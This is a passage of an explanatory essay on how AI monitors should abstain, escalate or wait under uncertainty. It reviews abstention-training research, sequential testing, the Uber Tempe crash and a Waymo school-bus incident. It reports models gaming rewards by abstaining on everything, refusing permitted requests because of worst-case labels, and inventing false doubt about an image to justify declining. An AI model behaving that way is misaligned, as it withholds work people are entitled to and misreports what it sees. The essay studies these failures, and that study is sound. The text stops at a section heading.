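| Training reward | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% | 98% | 56 | 45.5% |
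| RLCR | 45% | 39% | 5 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 89% | 52% | 24 | 66.0% |

(The two confidence columns cover only the questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gaps.)

RLCR's confidence was well calibrated but nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since its average confidence on the two differed by only six points. RLSR's confidence was less well calibrated but much better at separating the two. A plant needs both good calibration and good ranking. Recalibrating a model is easier than repairing a bad ranking, so it seems better to train the ranking first and then recalibrate on labelled plumes. On six other sets of questions, the tenth of answers in which RLSR was most confident were 62.0% accurate, against 59.1% for the untrained model. Training for correctness alone lowered this to 52.6%.

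The medical test in the same paper is less convincing than it looks because both systems answered so few questions. Luo and colleagues set a threshold on one half of a set of exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and applied it to the other half. RLSR met the target with 78.9% and RLCR missed it with 72.2%. But RLSR answered only 38 of the 1,273 questions (3.0%) and got 30 right, while RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right. One more right answer would have put RLCR above 75%. Either system would have sent at least 97% of the questions to a doctor.

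### Rewarding the description and the judgement separately

Both of those rewards need an answer that a grader can check. Somebody can find out later whether a plume was gas, but that doesn't show whether the picture justified the verdict, and the program that always answers "steam" would score very well.

*HumblePRM*, the paper that supplied the definition of an ambiguous image, instead trains a model to notice when the picture can't settle the matter. Its name refers to a process reward model, a second model that marks each step of the reasoning. (An outcome reward model marks only the end.) The model under training has to write three parts:

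1. Perception: what the image shows, including anything that might be a risk.
2. Calibration: whether that description is enough to commit to a conclusion.
3. The response itself.

The reward model learned from 3,000 worked examples, half of them with ambiguous images. The reasoning was sound in half of the 3,000 examples. In a quarter, the description was wrong but the judgement followed from it. In the last quarter, the description was right but the judgement didn't follow from it. For instance, an object was described as hidden, but the scene was then judged clearly safe. Reddy and colleagues wrote questions about what to do, such as how to store the unlabelled capsules, so that a confident answer would do harm if the dangerous reading were true. They also removed the word "safely" from the questions so that the model couldn't learn to hesitate whenever the word appeared.

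The model under training, Qwen 3.5 2B, first imitated 1,000 examples to learn the format. Reinforcement learning then used another 2,500 pictures and questions without worked reasoning, scored by a reward model with 0.8 billion parameters. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues trained a second reward model of the same size on the same examples, including the corrupted ones, but with a label only on the final response. The two versions therefore differed only in where the labels fell. They repeated the training on Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from another family, with the same reward models:

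| | Untrained | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 2B** | | | |
| Accuracy on clear images | 47.4% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Abstained on ambiguous images, first rubric | 48.7% | 48.3% | 61.6% |
| Abstained on ambiguous images, second rubric | 21.8% | 72.5% | 91.1% |
| Abstained on clear, safe images | 0.26% | 11.7% | 4.84% |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | | | |
| Accuracy on clear images | 60.1% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
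| Abstained on ambiguous images, first rubric | 59.0% | 55.4% | 63.6% |
| Abstained on ambiguous images, second rubric | 12.1% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Abstained on clear, safe images | 0.17% | 1.25% | 1.76% |

Under both rubrics, step rewards produced more abstention on ambiguous images than the outcome reward did. For Qwen, they also produced less than half as much needless abstention. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because a model that had simply become more likely to abstain on any image would have abstained needlessly more often.

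The size of the effect is much harder to determine. Under the first rubric, the grader chooses between two labels, one for acting on a clear verdict and one for declining because of the ambiguity. The second rubric adds a label for models that didn't answer for some other reason. Its rates appear to leave those responses out, since the shares that helped and abstained always add up to 100%. The two rubrics can't both be right about the untrained Qwen. If it declined because of ambiguity on 48.7% of the images, its abstention rate under the second rubric should be at least that high, but it is 21.8%. The outcome reward also shows no gain under the first rubric, while under the second it accounts for 51 of the 69 points that separate the untrained model from the one trained with step rewards.

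The comparison is also narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. Reddy and colleagues argue for step rewards on the grounds that ordinary training rewards confident answers whether or not the image supports them, but their outcome labels already count abstention as the right response to an ambiguous image. The experiment therefore tests whether grading the steps helps when abstention is already rewarded. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit would come from rewarding abstention alone. Both trained versions had also imitated examples before reinforcement learning began, and the paper reports no score for a model trained only by imitation.

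The Gemma result is weaker. Step rewards added less than five points under the first rubric, and under the second, Gemma still helped with 61% of the ambiguous images counted. Reddy and colleagues ran each training setup once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Even without that variation, a five-point gap on 931 questions is only about twice the usual sampling error.

The test images were synthetic, like the training images, and no human checked their labels either. Three frontier models had to agree that an image was ambiguous, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also graded the responses. One of the stranger test items shows a stack of unlabelled boxes in a warehouse and asks which financial product to invest in. Declining to answer is reasonable, but it takes much less skill than noticing that an ordinary white plume might be gas.

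He and Chen tried to train the decision more directly. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a one-letter decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before it gives its reasons and response. Training uses the model's hidden states to predict the correct letter and pushes the scores of the two letters apart. It also makes the reasons and response less likely after the wrong letter, because otherwise a model can pick U and answer anyway.

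On their photographs, the share of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. Always answering would have scored 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3% to 88.7%. An earlier attempt that only shifted the hidden states toward those the model produces when asked about answerability made almost no difference, which suggests that training has to act on the decision itself. The gains may not generalize, because the underlying signal was close to chance on two other collections.

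### The case for a filter outside the model

Two papers from October 2026 question whether it is worth training the decision into the model. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of abstention training compare models unfairly. For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The researchers therefore make both models answer the same share of questions.

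At equal coverage, a model can make fewer errors only by giving better answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 wrong, and then withholds 30 of its answers, of which 24 were wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. If training also turns a net seven of the remaining wrong answers into right ones, the better answers reduce the errors to 9, or 13%, without any change in the model's ability to tell when to abstain.

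Zhang and colleagues applied this split to TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of trivia questions, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter that asked the untrained model each question several times and checked whether the answers meant the same thing. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

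So they trained the models only for accuracy and added a filter afterwards. When the filter was a probe of the model's hidden states, the error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's, and this method won 17 of 27 comparisons, a fairly even result. The whole advantage came from the one reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was lower by an average of 0.3 points.

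The evidence is stronger that changing the reward gives little control over how often a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL three times per model and dataset, with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively, so coverage should fall a lot from the first setting to the last. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. A plant that retrained its monitor with a new reward or penalty for escalating might therefore see little change in how often the monitor escalates, whereas it could adjust a filter's threshold in moments.

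Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a larger model. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning with penalties. They also tried two filters. One asked the original model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the result on 500 questions. The other was a separately trained selector, which had learned from 8,000 graded answers. These are the average scores at required confidences of 65% and 85%, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t (the same rule as before, on a smaller scale):

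| | TriviaQA score | Share answered | Share of answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 31% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector beat the calibrated filter on TriviaQA in all three training runs, and its lead held when people checked part of the grading. The reinforcement learning results changed direction from run to run. Terven and colleagues hadn't planned to compare reinforcement learning with the filters, and the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning on 504, so the table doesn't show that one approach is better in general. Calibration did matter for the filter, which scored −0.075 without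 it.

On NQ-Open, a second collection that none of the methods had trained on, every method scored worse than it would have by never answering. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities came from TriviaQA and were too high. A plant that installed a filter tuned at another plant would run the same risk.

The claim that an outside filter is easier to audit is only partly true, and neither paper tests it. Engineers can read the threshold, log every score and rerun last month's cases with a different setting. But the score may come from a probe or a second neural network, which is no easier to interpret than the model being filtered. The operator also can't tell from a score of 0.4 that the pressure log needs checking. To provide that information, developers have to train the model to describe what is missing, as *HumblePRM* does.

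It makes sense to divide the work between training and ordinary code. Training should teach the monitor to describe the plume accurately, name the missing evidence and give an honest probability for every plume, even when it's unsure. Ordinary code can then compare that probability with the escalation range. This also avoids a problem Zhang and colleagues found when they added a filter to a model that already abstains, which is that the filter can only make the model answer less often. The evidence for the filter comes entirely from trivia, where a model errs because it doesn't know a fact. Researchers still need to show that it works when the image lacks the necessary information.

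### When escalating becomes the easy way to score

A monitor that escalates every plume makes no errors of its own. With t at 90%, a model that is right 80% of the time loses an average of one point per question by answering, so it would score much better by escalating everything. Models also learn to do this easily. A model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would score even higher, but learning to do that takes much more training.

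Once a model has collapsed into constant abstention, further training may not reverse this. Reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same question, and if they all abstain, they all score zero and none beats the average. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model is normally a further safeguard. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that begin by losing points on average, and traces the collapse to the fading of both the reward signal and this safeguard. Terven and colleagues note that the comparison can also fail when every response in a group is an answer. Raising the required confidence then lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing from the change. It learns where the threshold is only from groups that mix answers and abstentions.

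UCPO adjusts rewards during training to prevent such a collapse, but it didn't reliably do so in tests by Zhang and colleagues. On one set of questions, a Qwen model trained with UCPO answered only 15%, and 27% of those answers were wrong. When the same model without UCPO training used the repeated-question filter to answer the same share of questions, 20% of its answers were wrong.

For the plant, which shortcut pays depends on how many leaks the training set contains. These are the average points per plume, from the reward table for the fallible reviewer, for a monitor that ignores the picture and always does the same thing:

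| Share of leaks in training | Always carry on | Always shut down | Always escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +3.4 | −46.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −86.8 | −31.8 | 0 |
| 50% | −447.8 | +27.3 | 0 |

At the real base rate, a model that responds to every plume the same way does best by never escalating. If 10% of its training plumes are leaks, it does best by always escalating, and if half are, by always shutting down. Engineers will nearly always add extra leaks, because otherwise the model would hardly see any. They then need to weight the examples back to the real base rate, or correct the model's probabilities afterwards and leave the decision to outside code. Otherwise, the monitor may escalate constantly because one in ten plumes in its training data was a leak.

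A model can also justify abstaining by inventing doubt, as in the baseball example, where it described the uniforms as blurred when they were not. Rewarding the judgement alone would reinforce this, because the judgement follows from the false description. *HumblePRM* scores the description separately, so the model loses points for the error. This check depends on how accurately the reward model reads images, and a model with 0.8 billion parameters may not read them very well.

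Labels can make a model too cautious. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, gave a fixed model 300 pictures with requests, along with notes from a safety dataset about what the user might intend. The notes often described the worst possible intent or motives that nothing in the picture or request supported. Adding them raised the share of responses that opened with a refusal from 12.9% to 45.0% and lowered the share that were both safe and helpful from 25.0% to 11.7%.

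Deng and colleagues then wrote new notes that recorded only the visible evidence, the unresolved questions and the plausible harmless readings. Refusals went back to 12.1%, and 41.7% of responses were both safe and helpful. Similar notes written for the wrong picture brought no such gain, so the model was using the notes' content. This first experiment involved no training, and it counted refusals, not escalations. Deng and colleagues went on to train a model with the new notes, and its share of safe and helpful responses on two combined test sets rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. People who label plumes for training should probably also record only what the evidence shows, such as "white vapour, no gas reading" instead of "possible explosion".

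Training on clear cases is the most direct control. The best clear cases look almost the same as the ambiguous ones, like the matched videos in *TRAPSBench*. A training set for the plant could pair each image of an ambiguous plume with the same image plus a steam-release permit, or the same image plus a high hydrocarbon reading. A model that has learned to escalate whenever it sees white vapour would fail on both kinds of clear case.

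The acceptable rate of needless escalation depends on cost, and even a low rate can produce many pointless messages. Reddy and colleagues call the rise in Qwen's rate from 0.26% to 4.84% mild. If one plume in 100 is ambiguous, then out of 10,000 plumes the untrained model would catch 22 of the 100 ambiguous ones and needlessly escalate 26 clear ones. The trained model would catch 91 and needlessly escalate 479. That might be a good trade at the plant's costs, but it means eighteen times as many pointless messages. Engineers can set a limit on the rate before training and reject any version of the model that exceeds it, however well it does on the ambiguous plumes.

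They should set a second limit for obvious leaks. The 4.84% covers only clear, safe images, so it doesn't measure how often the trained model hesitates when the danger is clear. If the gas sensor reads high and the camera shows a cloud spreading from the valve, the monitor should shut the line first and then send its message. The training set needs examples in which only that response earns credit.

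## Waiting, looking again and what to do meanwhile

The system has no reason to wait when a leak is obvious, but a doubtful plume will probably still be there in ten seconds, and the system will have to decide again. Each time, it can gather more evidence, ask a reviewer, or settle the matter by carrying on or shutting down. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a robot with a camera on its arm has a similar choice. After each view, its vision-language model can move the camera for another look, ask the user a question, or commit to an object.

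A robot picking an object off a table usually has time to look again, but if a plant camera has to turn for a better view of a leak, gas keeps escaping in the meantime. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats deciding how long to wait as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may show whether the system needs help, but something irreversible may happen while it waits.

### Wald's sequential test

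Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the classic rule for when to stop looking. For the plume, it works like this:

1. Choose a limit α on the false alarm rate and a limit β on the miss rate.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each look, multiply it by how many times likelier that picture is from gas than from steam.
3. Call the plume gas if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, call it steam if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise look again.

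With a 1% limit on false alarms and a 0.1% limit on misses, the upper threshold is 0.999 ÷ 0.01, or 99.9, and the lower one is 0.001 ÷ 0.99, or about 1/990. Suppose each look multiplies the ratio by three if it favours gas and divides it by three if it favours steam. Four looks in a row that favour gas give a ratio of 81 and five give 243, so it takes five to confirm a danger. Six in a row that favour steam give 1/729 and seven give 1/2,187, so it takes seven to rule a danger out. Ruling it out takes more looks because the limit on misses is stricter than the limit on false alarms.

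Real looks won't all agree. If a leak produces a gas-like picture 75% of the time and steam does so 25% of the time, each look shifts the odds threefold, but two conflicting looks cancel each other out. The test then takes about 10 looks on average for a leak and 14 for steam. A plan that fixed the number of looks in advance would need 27 to meet the same limits. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer looks on average, provided that the thresholds match those error rates exactly.

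Wald's simple formulas for the thresholds are approximate, because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. Here the test stops at a ratio of 243 instead of 99.9, which makes it stricter than necessary. The actual error rates are about 0.4% for false alarms and 0.05% for misses.

Low error rates don't make any particular plume likely to be gas, because that still depends on the base rate. Starting from one leak in 10,000 plumes, and using the costs and the fallible reviewer from earlier, the cheapest choice changes as follows:

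| Looks in a row favouring gas | Ratio | Chance of gas | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | Carry on |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27% | Carry on |
| 4 | 81 | 0.8% | Escalate |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% | Escalate |
| 7 | 2,187 | 18% | Escalate |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% | Shut down |

Five looks that all appear to confirm a leak are a good reason to ask someone but a poor reason to shut down, because steam is still about forty times more likely.

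### When more frames add nothing

The test multiplies the ratios together, which is correct only if the looks are independent once the true cause of the plume is fixed. Frames from one camera aren't independent. At 30 frames a second, the system could collect five gas-like frames in a sixth of a second, all showing the same vapour in the same light. In the extreme case, where every frame repeats the first, the test would call a quarter of steam plumes gas and clear a quarter of leaks, although its stated limits for those errors are 1% and 0.1%.

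Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts two reasons why software might misplace an oncoming car. Interference from rain can differ from frame to frame, so the errors may be independent, whereas a reflective surface on the car affects every frame. Low sun behind the plume at the plant is like the reflective surface, because it will still be there in the next few frames.

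There is a simple formula for how much repetition costs. If a system averages n equally good measurements whose errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten frames are worth 1.8, and no number of frames is worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found such upper limits to be "remarkably low".

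Asking several models, or one model several times, has the same limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Repeatedly checking one model's answer as it reasons provides even weaker evidence, because each check covers most of the same reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) concludes that agreement between such checks shows only that the answer hasn't changed during one line of reasoning.

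Errors with a lasting cause also come in runs, and long runs are more harmful than scattered errors. In a driving simulation, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead stopped reducing collisions once the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more than the rate. Missing every fourth frame of a leak may do no harm, but a monitor that misses the same number of frames in a row could miss the leak.

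A second camera angle adds evidence because the low sun won't be behind the plume from there, but fog would spoil both views. A gas sensor adds more because it responds to hydrocarbons, not the look of the vapour, and its errors have other causes, such as wind carrying the gas away. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the equivalent for cars, where sunlight blinds the camera while the radar goes on measuring distance. It also warns that a second sensor may not help when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines it, or when the sensors are misaligned but each appears to work normally.

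Designers therefore have to measure independence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that neural networks are not necessarily independent, even when they use different sources of data, though its experiments did not cover sensors as different as cameras and radar.

### Whether another look is worth the wait

Another look is useful only if it could change what the system does. Suppose a plume has a 5% chance of being gas. A look that raises or lowers the odds threefold would change that chance to 14% or 1.7%, and the system should send the case to the fallible reviewer either way. It might as well ask now and send the extra picture when it arrives.

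A stronger source can change the decision. Suppose a gas sensor needs ten seconds for a reading, and reads high for 90% of leaks and 2% of steam plumes. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same whatever the sensor reads, the average costs are:

| Chance of gas | Best choice now | Wait for the reading, then choose | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 (escalate) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 32.8 (escalate) | 6.1 | 26.6 |

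At 1%, the plant can keep running after a low reading, and no one needs to be alerted. At 30%, a high reading justifies an immediate shutdown, and after a low reading the case goes to the reviewer.

These figures leave out the harm from waiting ten seconds, which occurs only if the plume is gas. When a leak is more likely, the reading is more valuable, but it takes less added damage to make waiting the worse choice. At a 1% chance of a leak, waiting is better unless the delay adds more than about 250 to the damage from a leak. At 30%, the reading is ten times as valuable, but the limit falls to about 89 because a leak is thirty times as likely.

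Whether to wait also depends on how much designers value speed. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) proves that, when penalties for delay are additive, giving accuracy more weight relative to delay never enlarges the set of situations in which the system should alert someone immediately. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) shows that the best threshold for passing a case to an expert depends on the time left and the expert's backlog, since every case sent now delays the ones after it.

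### A formula for handing over partway

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a small language model should hand a task over while it is still writing its answer. The case goes to a stronger model, not to a person. The small model's software keeps a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right, and hands over when that estimate falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

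The terms are:

- q, the chance that the stronger model gets the answer right
- γ, the one-off cost of handing over, including the added delay
- L, the cost of a wrong final answer
- κ, the cost of each further step by the small model
- T − t, the number of steps it has left

The threshold rises when the helper is more reliable or the penalty for an error is larger, so the small model hands over more readily. A larger penalty for handing over lowers the threshold. At the last step, with a helper who is never wrong, the formula becomes 1 − γ/L, which is Chow's rule.

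The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding, so in Shaikh's simulation it handed tasks over too soon. The simulated small model was right 60% of the time, but the threshold began at about 83%, so the formula handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. A rule that allowed for waiting kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it rose to 75%. This rule handed over 40% of tasks overall, compared with 68% under the formula, and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

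Waiting did so well there because its penalty was small, at 0.002 per step compared with 0.15 for a handover. When Shaikh raised the penalty per step to 0.02, the best threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 of the 40 steps, which means handing over at once. A possible gas leak is more like this second case, except that in Shaikh's model the penalty for waiting ends at the handover, while at a plant the gas keeps flowing as the reviewer reads the message.

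Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks and two Qwen models. The small model solved 62.3% alone and 74.7% with handovers to the larger one. To reach about the same accuracy, a system that waited for each complete answer before deciding whether to hand over generated 43% more text. That comparison counts words from both models equally, which favors any system that uses the larger model. The estimate of success was little better than chance at the start of an answer (AUROC 0.51) and rose to 0.76 by the end, so an early handover rests on weaker evidence. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, and no threshold can help with those.

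Confident errors did the most harm. Shaikh's simulation disguised up to 30% of the failing cases as successes, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help.

### What to do while waiting

While it waits for an answer, the system needs a holding action that limits the damage if the danger is real, causes little disruption if it isn't, and leaves the reviewer a real choice.

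Suppose half of all leaks would do their damage before the reviewer answered, and slowing the flow would cut that to one in ten. The reviewer catches 90% of the leaks that are still harmless when the answer comes. Slowing the flow then reduces the expected loss by 0.4 × 900 × p, where p is the chance of gas. For the plume with a 1% chance, the reduction is 3.6. If slowing the flow itself causes a loss of 2, the system should slow it as soon as it sends the message. The system should ask and leave everything running if the chance is below about 0.6%. Each holding action has its own threshold, which needn't match the threshold for asking.

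Whether stopping is safe for a driverless car depends on where it is. In a car park, a car that can't tell whether a shape ahead is a carrier bag or a crouching child can nearly always stop and wait safely, though this may annoy the driver behind. On a railway crossing, stopping leaves the car in the path of a train, so it should clear the tracks first and stop on the far side.

But if the doubtful shape is just beyond the tracks, the car has nowhere good to stop, and the mistake was to enter the crossing. Human drivers already have a rule not to drive onto a crossing until there is room to leave it. Similarly, an AI system should check that a safe holding action will be available before it enters any place where stopping is dangerous. It has to check early, when it may have no doubts at all.

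Closing valve 12 at the plant helps if the leak is downstream of it. If the leak is upstream, closing the valve can raise the pressure at the leak and make it worse. "Close the nearest valve" is therefore a bad general rule, and engineers need to work out a holding action for each stretch of pipe before the monitor goes into service. They should also consider what happens if many systems take their holding actions at once, as when Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets during a blackout.

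### When nobody answers

The deadline for an answer depends on how late the system can act and still succeed. If a leak might ignite after two minutes and a shutdown takes forty seconds, the system can wait at most eighty seconds, including any delay from a slow remote link.

A missing reply gives the system no information about the plume, since the reviewer may be busy or asleep, or the message may never have arrived. If the system went back to full flow whenever it got no reply, it would do so after every plume while the link was broken. Shutting down instead could close the plant repeatedly over steam because one reviewer was absent.

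Once the deadline passes, the system faces the same choice as it would with no reviewer, and by default it should shut down if the chance of gas is above 4.8%. For the plume with a 1% chance of being gas, carrying on costs 10 on average and shutting down costs 49.5, so the system should carry on, even though the case was worth waking somebody for. Engineers who find this unacceptable are putting the cost of a miss at 4,950 or more, not 1,000, and should change the figure everywhere else it appears.

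It is usually better for the system to keep the flow low, send the case to a second person and keep looking. By the time that person answers, the system may have a sensor reading, or the plume may have drifted away. The original message should state the deadline and the default so that the reviewer knows what will happen if they don't answer, for example "If nobody answers by 14:05, I will keep the line at half flow and call the shift manager."

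### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of what the software recorded:

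| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
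| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. This is the opposite of counting one frame five times, because the sensors supplied several seconds of real evidence and the software kept discarding what it had accumulated.

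Most of the uncertainty was about whether the object was a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, but this made little difference to what the car should do about something crossing into its lane. A system that kept estimating whether the object would be in the car's path could have braked, or at least alerted the operator, without classifying it.

Uber included the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, so in effect the system escalated the case to the operator without notifying her. She had been looking down for most of the previous five seconds, and the NTSB found that her phone was streaming a video.

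The 4.4 seconds before the delay probably mattered more than the delay itself, though the delay is better known. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would only have slowed the car from 43 mph to the mid-30s. The hardest braking the road surface allowed would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, roughly the distance it had left, so the car might still have crashed, but at a much lower speed. Its actual speed just before impact was 39 mph. Uber designed the software not to brake hard when doing so could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it.

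A holding action would have been better than doing nothing during that second. Braking that built up at the permitted rate to half the software's limit would have slowed the car by about 5 mph in that time, and the car could have sped up again if the hazard proved false. Braking would still have carried some risk. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that NTSB lists for Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind, though NTSB doesn't say how many involved sudden braking.

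Uber already had a sensible default for less urgent handovers. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, it alerted the operator early. If the operator didn't take over, it sounded a second alert and slowed down gradually. The emergency procedure instead alerted the operator when the time to respond had nearly run out.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

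After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests the delay may never have been necessary. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where the software had more time to confirm a hazard.

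## The people who answer, and how their answers fail

In Tempe, the operator got no signal that the software needed help until it was too late to give any. Even a prompt request for help is useful only if the person sees more than the system or judges better, answers in time and has the authority to decide, and if other people and machines then act on the answer. Recent cases involving driverless taxis and a school's gun detector have tested each of these conditions.

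### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. According to the preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi stopped, and its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Four other cars had passed the bus before the agent answered. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not determined the cause.

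The software had correctly chosen to hold, but it stopped holding because a person gave it false information. The morning was clear and the road was dry, so someone standing on the pavement could hardly have made the same mistake. But a remote agent sees only what the car sends, and the preliminary facts don't include what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent took to answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless-vehicle companies, raises two possible explanations, though neither looks very likely. The first is that the agent may not have held a US driving licence. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. The second is that a slow connection may have delivered an outdated picture. Waymo gave its average one-way delay for agents in the US as 150 milliseconds,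 and the stop arms were still out when the taxi drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. A frozen picture or inattention would fit the facts equally well.

Two federal bodies with different roles are examining Waymo's conduct around school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, explains that the NTSB looks for causes and makes nonbinding recommendations, while NHTSA, the road safety regulator, runs investigations that can lead to recalls. The recall came first, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes a software defect that appeared with an August 2025 update. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17, 2025. The recall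 report does not mention remote agents.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether that software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the recorded violations happened after the fix. The January 12 incident did too, but in that case the taxi drove on after the agent gave a wrong answer, which no change to how the software yields to priority vehicles would have corrected. One case can't show how many of the other incidents began the same way.

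The question was a poor one because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could have meant that the lights were off or that the vehicle was something else, and an agent who couldn't make out the lights might also have said "No". It's too early to say that the yes-or-no form hid the evidence without knowing which pictures came with the question or whether the agent could answer "can't tell". But the wording left out what would happen next, and an agent asked to label an object may take less care than one asked for permission to drive past a bus full of children.

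Separate questions would also make mistakes easier to catch, because a bare "No" gives the software very little to check. If an agent says that no stop arm is out but the car's cameras show something red and octagonal on the side of the bus, the software can act on that specific contradiction.

### Whether the system should keep its own doubt

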